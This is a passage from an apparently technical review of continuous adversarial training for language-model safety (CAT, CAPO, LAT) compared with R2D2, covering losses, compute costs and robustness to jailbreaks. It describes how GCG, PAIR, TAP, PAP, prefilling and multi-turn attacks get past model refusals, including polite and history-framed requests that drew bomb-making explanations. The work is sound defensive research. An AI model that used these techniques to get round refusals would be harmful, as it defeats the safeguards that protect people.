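$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log p(y) - \log\big(1-p(\hat y)\big)$$

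on the same shifted activations, plus a term for harmless conversations. The two losses are identical except that the safe and harmful replies have changed places. The attack in CAT pursues only the harmful reply, while this one also works directly against the refusal.

The defence loss contains the term −log(1 − p), which Xhonneux and colleagues had found unworkable. Sheshadri and colleagues still obtained models that kept most of their general ability, whether they attacked only the embeddings or the inner layers as well. The problem with this term therefore probably depends on other details of the training.

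The data also differ from CAT's. Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model to write harmful requests, a second to answer them helpfully, and Llama 2 to refuse them. The model in training sees many different refusals instead of a single stock sentence, so it is less likely to learn to answer every prompt with the same phrase.

The attacks shift activations only at the prompt's token positions. The attack and the defence train on different replies to the same prompt, so a shift at the positions of one reply would not apply to the other.

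In the other form of LAT, the attack tries only to prevent the refusal. A version of Llama 3 trained this way lost less general ability than the targeted version, and against most attacks it was about as robust or slightly less so. It did much worse against GCG and against prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Both attacks try to start the model on a compliant answer, as the targeted attack does during training.

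Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted LAT to remove trojans, replacing the two losses with a preference loss close to CAPO's. This loss also compares the attacked model with a frozen copy that is not under attack. Unlike CAPO, their method keeps a separate preference loss on helpful replies, so it checks ordinary behaviour directly.

### Two ways to keep a LAT model useful

The term for harmless conversations in targeted LAT comes in two versions, both of which use UltraChat and neither of which involves an attack. The first is supervised fine-tuning, the same utility loss as in CAT:

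$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each position in the conversation it compares the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to every token v in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta_0}(v)}{P_\theta(v)}$$

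Suppose the original model, at some point in a harmless conversation, gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the UltraChat text contains the second. Before any training, the fine-tuning loss is already −log 0.3 ≈ 1.2, and it pushes the model towards the second word. The KL penalty is zero because the model hasn't changed yet, and it grows only if the probabilities move away from 60%, 30% and 10%.

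Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to imitate UltraChat, while the KL penalty teaches it to keep behaving as before. This difference matters most when the model is better than the data, because a strong model that imitates weaker conversations may get worse at answering, even if it never refuses anything. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for the more capable Llama 3, and found that the KL penalty generally gave better results. However, the KL penalty requires running the frozen original model on the harmless text.

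CAPO also uses a frozen reference model, but on harmful prompts, where it limits how firmly the trained model learns to refuse. The KL penalty protects usefulness more directly because it applies the reference to harmless prompts, where over-refusal would appear.

### Choosing the layers

Unlike CAT, LAT requires choosing which layer to apply the shifts to. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and, for language models, settled on fairly early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. They found LAT sensitive to this choice and less predictable than training on embeddings.

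Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking several layers at once. They chose four layers spread roughly evenly through the network, using layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 for trojans. Each layer has its own radius, and the attack optimises all four sets of shifts together. In the jailbreak experiments, they also attacked the embeddings.

Later researchers have used similar settings. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, re-implemented LAT as a baseline for their own defence. They attacked the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24 with a radius of 6, and took 16 attack steps with a learning rate of 0.001. They trained LoRA adapters for 500 steps, with four updates of the model for every round of attack. Their objective is

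$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<6}\; L\big(g_\theta(a_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(a_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

This attack is targeted because the second term contains the harmful reply. The attack raises the same quantity that training lowers, so this version, unlike CAT, is a true min-max problem.

### Choosing the radius

With ε = 0 there is no attack, and CAT becomes ordinary refusal training with utility data. Raising ε gives the attack more options, since a larger ball contains every shift in a smaller one. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no limit could make every one of their models comply, including the adversarially trained ones. An ε that allows nearly unlimited shifts is too large for training, because the attack can then change what the prompt means and the model can hardly use it. The model can still lower its loss by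 giving the same refusal to every prompt.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of a model's embeddings, so a value of 0.05 apparently allows a shift of about 5% of a typical embedding. Among the models with 7 billion parameters, they used 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For the smaller Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the main text gives 0.1, but the table of settings lists 0.3 for both models with CAT, and 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO.

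They also varied ε and β in CAPO on Gemma and measured each model's MMLU score and GCG loss. The GCG loss is the loss on the harmful reply after GCG's search, so a higher value means a more robust model.

As β rose from 0 to 0.5, MMLU rose from about 25% to 38% and the GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, which means the probability of the harmful reply rose from about 0.2% to 45%. This is consistent with the formula, in which a smaller β gives a larger target margin (1 at β = 0.5, 2 at β = 0.25 and 5 at β = 0.1). The target would be infinite at β = 0, so the run labelled β = 0 must have used a very small value or some special handling. Its MMLU score of 25% matches random guessing on four-option questions.

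The paper contradicts itself on the effect of ε. The main text associates a larger ε with more robustness and less utility, but the appendix shows the opposite. There, as ε increases from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss falls from 14.9 to nearly 0 and MMLU rises from 0 to about 39%.

Another result in the paper supports the main text. As ε shrinks towards zero, CAPO turns into IPO without an attack, and Gemma trained that way kept its MMLU score (38.8%, against 38.9% before training) and gained almost no robustness. The smallest radius should therefore give a high MMLU score and a low GCG loss, so the appendix has probably swapped the two ends of the range. But that correction implies an MMLU score of 0 at ε = 0.1, while the finished CAPO version of Gemma, which has the same radius in the table of settings, scored 37.5%. The sweep may have used a different β or a different scale for ε, so although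 its direction is believable, it doesn't establish the radius at which a model breaks.

In a wider sweep of seven CAPO models, with ε between 0.00125 and 0.3, the results ranged from robust models with no utility to models slightly less robust than the original. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under GCG and the loss under the embedding attack, and suggest that developers could evaluate models with the embedding attack instead of GCG because it needs less compute. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. A badly damaged model gives every sensible reply a low probability, including the harmful one, so a high loss under both attacks can reflect damage as well as robustness. A few damaged models could therefore produce much of the correlation.

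Radii are even harder to interpret in LAT. Different numbers in an activation vary over different ranges, so a shift of a given length can have a much larger effect in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the distances to account for this and saw no clear difference. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues reshaped the ball to match how activations vary, and the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Both groups chose their radii by trial and error, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the radius is hard to choose in a principled way.

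Nor does the radius alone determine how strong an attack is. In the settings of Assogba and colleagues, if each of the 16 steps moved every number by at most 0.001, as a signed step of that size would, a vector of 4,096 numbers could travel no further than

$$16 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.02$$

from its starting point. A search that began at zero would then never come near the limit of 6, and the number and size of the steps would determine the attack's strength. Two LAT runs with the same radius can therefore train against attacks of quite different strength.

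## How much compute does continuous training save?

Continuous training takes ten to seven hundred times less compute than R2D2, depending on the unit of measurement. Counting passes through the model gives the largest figures, and counting processor-hours or dollars gives the smallest. They differ so much because one pass can take many times longer than another.

### Counting passes

Xhonneux and colleagues count every forward and backward pass in a training run. If each update uses u harmless and h harmful examples, an attack on one example takes a passes, and the run has T updates, their total is

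$$N = T\,\big[\,2(u+2h) + h\,a\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the training itself, where each harmful example counts twice because it has two replies. The second term is the attack, with a = 2,570 for R2D2 and only 20 for the ten gradient steps of CAT and CAPO. The three totals are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{R2D2:}\quad & 2000\,[\,2(224+64) + 32\times 2570\,] = 165{,}632{,}000\\
\text{CAPO:}\quad & 360\,[\,2(0+128) + 64\times 20\,] = 552{,}960\\
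\text{CAT:}\quad & 780\,[\,2(54+16) + 8\times 20\,] = 234{,}000
\end{aligned}$$

Xhonneux and colleagues' headline figure, a 299-fold saving, compares R2D2 with CAPO. Against CAT, the same count gives a factor of about 708.

These formulas contain two errors, neither of which matters much. CAT's batch should contain 56 harmless examples, not 54, which lowers its factor to about 699. CAPO's total leaves out the frozen reference model, which must score both replies to every prompt. If CAPO repeated that work at every update, its factor would fall to about 277.

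Continuous training saves compute partly because each attack requires less of it. CAT and CAPO use 128.5 times fewer passes than R2D2 to attack one example. They also have shorter training runs and attack fewer examples. The table shows the two effects separately, along with a recount in which a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb.

| | R2D2 | CAPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
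| Attacks in the whole run | 64,000 | 23,040 | 6,240 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 552,960 | 234,000 |
| Saving against R2D2 | – | 299.5× | 708× |
| Total with backward passes counted double | 166,528,000 | 829,440 | 351,000 |
| Saving against R2D2 | – | 201× | 474× |
| Passes per attacked example, including training | 2,588 | 24 | 37.5 |
| Saving against R2D2 | – | 108× | 69× |

The last row is the fairest comparison of the methods themselves, because training on fewer attacks doesn't count as a saving there. On that measure, CAPO saves more than CAT because it runs no passes on harmless conversations. A shorter run still saves compute if the resulting model is equally robust, but a developer could also shorten an R2D2 run.

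Counting each backward pass double probably overcorrects. The rule of thumb assumes that a backward pass computes gradients for both the activations and the weights, each of which takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A continuous attack needs no gradients for the weights, and training with LoRA adapters needs them only for the small added matrices. The true factors in this kind of count should therefore be closer to the original 299 and 708 than to the recounted 201 and 474.

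The number of attack steps also affects the number of passes. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a version of CAPO that takes one large step instead of ten. This cut the run to 138,240 passes, a quarter of the original. GCG then succeeded on 3 of 40 requests (7.5%), compared with 7 (17.5%) after the ten-step version. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. The same change would cut CAT's passes by only about half, because nearly half of them are used for ordinary training.

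### How large was the R2D2 run?

All of these factors assume that R2D2's run used 64,000 attacks, the higher of the two counts. The account by Mazeika and colleagues implies 4,000 attacks, for which the search would take only about 10.3 million passes. The saving would then be about 44-fold for CAT and 19-fold for CAPO.

The length of the run gives a way to check. It took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100s, which is 128 A100-hours. At 20 minutes for a full GCG attack, each of the 500 steps takes about 2.4 seconds on one A100, and the search would take the following times:

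| Assumed size of the run | GCG steps | A100-hours for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 updates, 8 attacks each | 20,000 | 13 |
| 2,000 updates, 32 attacks each | 320,000 | 213 |
| 500 updates, 8 attacks on each of 8 processors | 160,000 | 107 |

The first row is the run that Mazeika and colleagues describe, and the second is the run that Xhonneux and colleagues count. Neither comes close to 128 hours. The third row is a guess at how to reconcile them. If "eight" meant eight per processor, the search would take 107 hours and leave 21 for training. That run would have about 82 million passes, and CAT's saving would be roughly 350-fold. *MixAT* lists 2,000 updates beside the 16 hours, which combines the two accounts without explaining the difference.

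Based on the pass count, CAT's estimated saving is therefore between 44-fold and 708-fold. The figure of 128 A100-hours is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many attacks the run contained.

### From passes to processor-hours

Xhonneux and colleagues also timed single updates of Mistral-7B on one A100. An R2D2 update took 1,567.8 seconds, about 490 times as long as a CAT update, which took 3.2 seconds. R2D2's batch is four times as large, so it took about 122 times as long per training example. They also report 3.2 seconds for CAPO, although a CAPO update has five times as many passes as a CAT update. CAPO's shorter texts may partly offset the extra passes.

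Multiplying these timings by the number of updates implies 871 A100-hours for R2D2 and about 42 minutes for CAT. R2D2 would therefore use more than 1,200 times as much compute as CAT.

The saving is much smaller over complete training runs. *MixAT* compares training costs on Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral-7B. CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s, or 13.3 A100-hours, which cost $20 at $1.50 per A100-hour. For R2D2, the paper uses Mazeika and colleagues' figure of 128 A100-hours instead of a new run. At the same price, that comes to $192, or 9.6 times as much as CAT. LAT took 1 hour and 40 minutes on one H200, a newer Nvidia processor with more memory. At about $5 an hour, that comes to $8.30, so R2D2 cost 23 times as much as LAT.

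R2D2 took about a seventh of the hours that the single-update timings imply, and CAT took about 19 times as many. Together, these discrepancies reduce the saving from more than 1,200-fold to about tenfold.

For R2D2, much of the discrepancy comes from differences in how fast the groups run GCG. If nearly all of the 1,567.8 seconds went to the search, each GCG step took about 9.8 seconds. The same step takes about 2.4 seconds at Mazeika and colleagues' speed, and about 4.3 at the speed *MixAT* gives for testing. At the fastest of these speeds, R2D2's implied 871 hours would fall to 213. The remaining difference could come from the uncertain number of attacks in the run. The differences in speed are well documented, but it is unclear whether they come from the code, the lengths of the texts, the number of candidates the program runs at once or something else.

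One possible cause is caching. GCG changes only the suffix, so a program can process the harmful request once, store the results and reuse them for all 512 candidates. This would make each pass shorter without changing the number of passes. Caching would fit the fast timings, but no measurement confirms that it caused them.

The number of updates doesn't explain the difference in CAT's compute, because the *MixAT* run had 760 and the original had 780. Each update in the *MixAT* run took about 32 seconds on two A100s, compared with 3.2 seconds on one in the original.

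The best-supported explanation for CAT's long run is the time that ordinary training takes. *MixAT* includes a version of training that uses only reworded requests, without the continuous attack. On Zephyr-7B, this version took 2 hours and 50 minutes for 300 updates, compared with 4 hours for the version with the continuous attack. About 70% of the 4 hours therefore went to work other than the continuous attack. For the other three models in the comparison, the share ranged from 57% to 83%.

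If CAT divides its time similarly, about 9.4 of its 13.3 hours go to ordinary training. Removing the attack time entirely would then raise the saving over R2D2 only from 9.6-fold to about 14-fold. Seven out of eight of CAT's training examples are harmless conversations, so most of the ordinary training time probably goes to utility data. The pass count doesn't reflect this because a pass over a long conversation counts the same as a pass over a one-sentence request.

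The saving is 708-fold in passes but only 9.6-fold in hours, and text length alone can't explain this gap of about 74-fold. CAT cuts its texts off at 256 tokens. A GCG candidate contains a short request, a suffix of about 20 tokens and the opening of a reply, or perhaps 70 tokens in all. Even if every CAT example reached 256 tokens, each pass would process less than four times as many tokens as a GCG pass.

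Batch size probably accounts for some of the rest. GCG can test hundreds of candidates together, and it only runs them forward, so it doesn't need to store their intermediate activations. A continuous attack has to store activations for the backward pass, and CAT attacks only eight examples at each update. Processors usually work more efficiently on large batches, so GCG's passes should be faster on average. The size of this effect in these runs is unknown.

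Hardware has a clearer effect. CAT needed 47 gigabytes of memory on Zephyr-7B, more than a single 40-gigabyte A100 from the *MixAT* experiments could hold. Dividing a model between processors often leaves one idle while another works. One mixed training run took 8 A100-hours on two A100s and 2.1 hours on a single H200. The cost hardly changed, because an H200 costs more than three times as much per hour. For Llama3-8B, which needed three A100s, moving to one H200 cut the cost by more than half. CAT's saving over R2D2 could therefore be somewhat larger on better-suited hardware, though R2D2 might also cost less there.

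Some of CAT's compute savings come from its LoRA adapters and 4-bit weights, which discrete training can also use. The difference in compute between CAT and R2D2 therefore reflects their entire training recipes, not only their kinds of attack.

### What "orders of magnitude" means for LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues state that targeted LAT outperforms R2D2 with "orders of magnitude less compute". They follow Xhonneux and colleagues in counting passes, but express the totals relative to refusal training without an attack. LAT takes 9 times as many passes as this baseline and R2D2 takes 6,558 times as many, so R2D2 takes about 729 times as many passes as LAT.

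Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2. This saving is about one and a half orders of magnitude, much smaller than the saving in passes, which is nearly three.

The 36-fold figure is better evidence than the tenfold saving for CAT in one respect, because the same group ran both methods on the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The hardware may have differed, however. R2D2 used eight GPUs and the other methods used one, either an A100 or the newer H100. Every run finished in less than 12 hours, so R2D2 took less than 96 GPU-hours and LAT, at one thirty-sixth of that, took less than about 2.7. The 1 hour and 40 minutes that LAT took on an H200 in *MixAT* is consistent with this limit.

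Attacking inner layers adds little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version that attacked only the embeddings, and both versions have a relative count of 9. One backward pass can supply gradients for the embeddings and all the attacked layers, so a program can adjust all the shifts together.

In *MixAT*, LAT used less compute than CAT mainly because it ran for 100 updates instead of 760. On a 14-billion-parameter model, each LAT update used more H200 time than a CAT update, about 81 seconds compared with about 54.

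The evidence suggests that a complete run on a model with 7 billion parameters takes roughly 10 to 40 times less processor time with continuous training than with discrete training. That is enough to replace an eight-processor machine with one or two processors, but it is far less than the several-hundredfold saving you would expect from the pass counts.

### Larger models

The number of passes in a training run doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the arithmetic in each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Cost should therefore grow roughly linearly with size. *MixAT* reports costs that fit this expectation for models of up to 32 billion parameters:

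| Model | CAT hardware and time | CAT cost | LAT time on one H200 | LAT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | $20.0 | 1 h 40 min | $8.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 A100s, 7 h 10 min | $32.3 | 1 h 25 min | $7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 H200s, 5 h 40 min | $56.7 | 2 h 15 min | $11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 H200s, 11 h 20 min | $113.3 | – | – |

CAT's two Qwen runs are the easiest to compare because they used the same hardware and the same number of updates. The larger model has 2.3 times as many parameters and cost twice as much to train. Across all four models, CAT cost between about $2.90 and $4.10 per billion parameters. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the hardware varied, and LAT was even slightly cheaper on Llama3-8B than on Zephyr-7B.

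Memory use also grows with model size, from 47 gigabytes for CAT on Zephyr-7B to 151 gigabytes on Qwen2.5-32B. If a model doesn't fit on one processor, the developer has to split it across several, which can add waiting time as well as hardware.

The proportional saving over R2D2 probably changes little with model size, since the cost of GCG's passes grows in the same way. *MixAT* provides some indirect evidence, as adding a small share of GCG attacks to its training multiplied the cost by about eight at 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If R2D2's cost also grows linearly, training a 32-billion-parameter model with it would cost about $880, compared with CAT's $113.

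The 32-billion-parameter model is the largest that any of these research groups trained adversarially. Xhonneux and colleagues left models of 70 billion parameters and more to future work because they lacked the compute. Extending the same straight lines to 70 billion gives about $250 for CAT and $1,900 for R2D2, but no run at that size supports either figure. A large company could easily afford both, but its actual bill could be much higher. Cost grows with text length and the number of attacks, and these runs use short texts and only a few thousand attacks.

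### Tuning and testing

The compute used in a training run does not include the unsuccessful runs before it. Continuous training has several settings to tune, including the radius, the step size and, in CAT, the loss weights and cut-offs. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that these need careful selection and expect that a better search alone would improve their results.

Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments. That equals about 143 CAT runs at the GPU-hours per run given in *MixAT*, or 15 R2D2 runs, so one successful run may use only a small share of a research project's compute. The total combines hours on different processors and includes both training and testing, so it doesn't show how much went to tuning.

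At a tenfold saving, ten trial runs of CAT use about as much compute as one run of R2D2. But R2D2 also has settings to tune, such as the pool size and the number of GCG steps, and ten trial runs of it would take 1,280 A100-hours. If both methods need similar amounts of tuning, the proportional saving stays the same and the absolute saving grows.

Unlike training, testing takes about the same amount of compute for both methods, because a developer who wants to know whether a model withstands GCG has to run GCG against it, whichever attack the training used. According to *MixAT*, GCG attacks on 240 HarmBench requests would take six days on one A100 for each model. That is 144 A100-hours ($216 at the same hourly price), more than R2D2's whole training run and about eleven times as much as CAT's.

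The usual test on 40 requests takes about 24 A100-hours at that speed, which is still almost twice CAT's training time. Training and testing together take about 37 A100-hours for CAT and 152 for R2D2, so CAT's saving drops from 9.6-fold to about fourfold. With 240 requests, the totals are 157 and 272 hours, and the saving is only 1.7-fold.

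## How well does each kind of training hold up against discrete attacks?

Discrete and continuous training both stop most suffix attacks but leave models vulnerable to reworded harmful requests. On Zephyr-7B, an attacker who tries several methods still gets harmful answers to roughly half or more of the requests, whether the model was trained with R2D2, CAT or LAT.

### CAT and CAPO in 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with CAT and two of them with CAPO as well. They attacked these models and the public R2D2 model with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and an in-context attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance before making the harmful request. The table gives success rates before and after training.

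| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 42% → 0% |
| Gemma, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 42% → 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 85% → 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 85% → 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 0% |
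| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 97.5% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| R2D2 (after training only) | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

(The paper's own table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and list of settings treat it as CAT.)

Averaged over the five models, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 60% to 7.5%, AutoDAN's from 32% to 1.5% and the in-context attack's from 65% to 0%. None of these attacks appeared in CAT's training, so robustness to shifted embeddings carried over to real text.

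CAT's protection carried over less well to PAIR, whose average success rate fell only from 49% to 28.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT made no difference to PAIR, and on Mistral, PAIR still succeeded on 31 of 40 requests. CAPO did better on Phi-3-Mini, where GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO-trained Phi-3-Mini as fully robust to the attacks they ran, but the in-context attack in their appendix succeeded 17.5% of the time.

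Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the "simple adaptive attack" that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, which combines a handwritten template with a search for a suffix. It broke the original Phi-3-Mini on every request but failed every time after CAT or CAPO. On the CAT version of Zephyr, it failed on all 39 requests for which the run finished. These results are encouraging, but the team used the standard commands from the attack's public code and didn't rewrite the template to suit the trained models, as a determined attacker would.

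Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack, asking politely, after finding in conversation that the R2D2 model refused blunt commands but would explain how to build a bomb if the request began with "Could you please". They rewrote the HarmBench requests as polite questions, which succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2. Among the models trained with CAT, the success rate was 15% for Mistral, 10% for Phi-3-Mini and zero for Gemma and Zephyr. Gemma did slightly worse with CAPO (10%) than without adversarial training (5%). The true rates may be higher, because the automatic classifier wrongly marked several harmful answers as safe.

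### How much do the attacks contribute?

Training on more refusals doesn't explain CAPO's results, because the control that Xhonneux and colleagues ran without attacks produced almost no gain in robustness. A different preference loss, negative preference optimisation, did no better. GCG's success rate stayed the same on Gemma and fell by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini.

This control supports the use of attacks in CAPO, but it is a weak test of refusal training in general. Without an attack, a model that already refuses needs only a small change to reach CAPO's target margin. CAT's toward and away losses require a larger change, and the paper has no attack-free control for them.

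When Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on Llama 3, they also trained a control model to refuse, using toward and away losses but no attacks. The table compares the original model, this control, and the model after LAT. The prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply, AutoPrompt searches for a suffix, and the many-shot attack combines a long list of compliant examples with GCG.

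| Attack | Original Llama 3 | Refusal training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, lowering the attack's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. Adding continuous attacks reduces the remaining rate about fourfold. Against PAIR, refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable, and only the version with continuous attacks did better than the original. So the continuous attacks are useful here, but comparing LAT with the original model exaggerates their contribution.

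Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. LAT was at least as good on all but one of nine measures of robustness and usefulness, and it was the most robust on average. But Llama 2 left little room for improvement, since PAIR and GCG each succeeded on fewer than 18% of requests before this training. The automatic grader also made mistakes. After reading some of the replies, they estimated that in some cases more than half of the recorded successes could be false. Differences of one or two percentage points are therefore hard to interpret.

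### The 2025 retest

*MixAT* compares the methods under more attacks, adding PAP, TAP and a set of jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online. It uses 40 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright. "Released" models are those the original researchers published, and "retrained" models come from rerunning their public code. The last column also counts direct requests.

| Model | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | GCG | At least one |
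|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr-7B** | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| R2D2, released | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 45% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CAT, released | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| CAT, retrained | 25% | 27.5% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| LAT with KL penalty, retrained | 62.5% | 85% | 85% | 37.5% | 80% | 45% | 97.5% |
| LAT with fine-tuning, retrained | 30% | 30% | 27.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 20% | 52.5% |
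| **Llama3-8B** | 45% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| CAT, retrained | 30% | 47.5% | 70% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released | 22.5% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| LAT, retrained | 30% | 20% | 37.5% | 0% | 52.5% | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 57.5% | 75% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| CAT, retrained | 30% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 92.5% |
| LAT, retrained | 30% | 30% | 42.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 75% |
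| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 17.5% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| CAT, retrained | 27.5% | 40% | 65% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 82.5% |

The at-least-one rates look much worse than the 2024 results, mainly because the list of attacks is longer. For CAT on Zephyr, GCG had a 5% success rate in both the retest and Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, and AutoDAN's rate was nearly the same in both. The success rates of their four attacks add up to 15%, so together those attacks could have succeeded on at most 15% of requests. PAP and TAP, which they didn't run, each succeeded on about 40% of requests in the retest, and PAIR also did much better than in their tests.

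R2D2 protects best against GCG, the attack it trains on. GCG never succeeded against it, but PAP succeeded on 26 of the 31 requests where at least one attack worked, and the human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 18. Training on another type of discrete attack has a different weakness. *MixAT* reports that when Zephyr was trained on PAP rewordings without any continuous attack, PAP's success rate fell to 2.5%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time.

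CAT protects models better against attacks that keep the wording of a request than against attacks that change it. GCG, AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks generally keep the request and add text around it, and none of them succeeded on more than 12.5% of requests for any CAT model. PAP, TAP and PAIR reword the request, and each succeeded on at least 25% for every CAT model. On Llama3-8B, CAT provided no protection against TAP or PAIR. CAT may be weaker against rewording because it always trains on small shifts around the original wording, which a suffix leaves in place.

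LAT is less consistent. On Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the retrained LAT models resisted TAP and PAIR better than the CAT models but were more vulnerable to GCG. The human-written jailbreaks succeeded 2.5% of the time on one LAT model and 80% on another. On Zephyr, the version with the KL penalty was barely more robust than the original model, and the version with fine-tuning reached its 52.5% by losing so much ability that its MMLU score was below random guessing.

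The released Llama 3 model has the best result for continuous training in the table, with an at-least-one rate of 40%. However, when the retesters trained their own version with the public code, the rate was 67.5%. PAIR's success rate nearly doubled, the rate for human-written jailbreaks doubled, and GCG's rose from zero to 17.5%. The reason is unclear, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that LAT is difficult to tune and depends heavily on the dataset, layers and radius, so a small difference in set-up could matter. The 40% is evidence of what LAT can achieve, but until someone reproduces the released model, it is weaker evidence of what a developer should expect.

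### Attacks that adapt to the model

An attacker can search for prompts against the target model or reuse prompts that worked on another model. Reusing prompts takes less compute, but it gives a test that is easier for the model to pass. In *MixAT*, PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests against the version retrained with CAT, while PAIR prompts written for the CAT version itself succeeded on 55%. The figures were 7.5% and 27.5% for TAP, and 2.5% and 12.5% for GCG. Testing only with reused prompts would therefore have understated the attack success rate against CAT by a factor of about four or five.

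One exception suggests that CAT gives different models similar weaknesses. TAP prompts written against the CAT version of Zephyr worked on 47.5% of requests when sent to the CAT version of Llama 3, almost as many as when TAP attacked that model directly. The same prompts worked on only 22.5% of requests when sent to the original Llama 3. Similarly, PAIR prompts worked on 45% of requests with the CAT version and 22.5% with the original.

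For these prompts, CAT made Llama 3 easier to jailbreak. Training on UltraChat, where the assistant always tries to help, may have weakened some of the refusals Meta had already taught the model. PAIR's success also increased after refusal training on Llama 3, which fits this explanation. But nobody has tested it, and each percentage is based on only 40 requests.

Reused prompts also make R2D2's 7.5% under PAIR look doubtful. PAIR prompts written for the CAT model broke R2D2 on 20% of requests. TAP prompts written for the original Zephyr broke it on 25%, compared with 15% for TAP prompts written for R2D2 itself. A search aimed at R2D2 should do at least as well as prompts written for another model, so the direct attacks probably missed some of R2D2's weaknesses.

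The largest test of LAT uses fixed prompts. Assogba and colleagues used LAT to train four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, then applied 12 attacks to 404 harmful requests, giving 4,848 test prompts. Six attacks wrap the request in a template and six rewrite it, five of those using PAP strategies. LAT made all four models safer. On three of them it worked better than the defence the paper proposes, which shifts the model's activations while it answers, and on Llama 3.1 the two were about equal. The sample is more than a hundred times larger than the usual 40, so this is good evidence that LAT helps against known jailbreaks. The test doesn't measure how well LAT withstands an attacker who studies the model and adapts.

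PAIR and TAP revise their prompts after each failure, but every attempt is a single message. A more patient attacker can start with innocent questions and approach the harmful one over several turns. Assogba and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this kind of attack, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues found through manual testing that even a single message could get their Llama 3 model to explain how to make a petrol bomb. In that message, the user claimed to be studying twentieth-century history and asked about the weapon's past first.

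### How reliable are the figures?

A test of 40 requests has a wide margin of error from chance alone. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for some of the retest results.

| Result | Successes out of 40 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on R2D2 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| GCG on CAT, released | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
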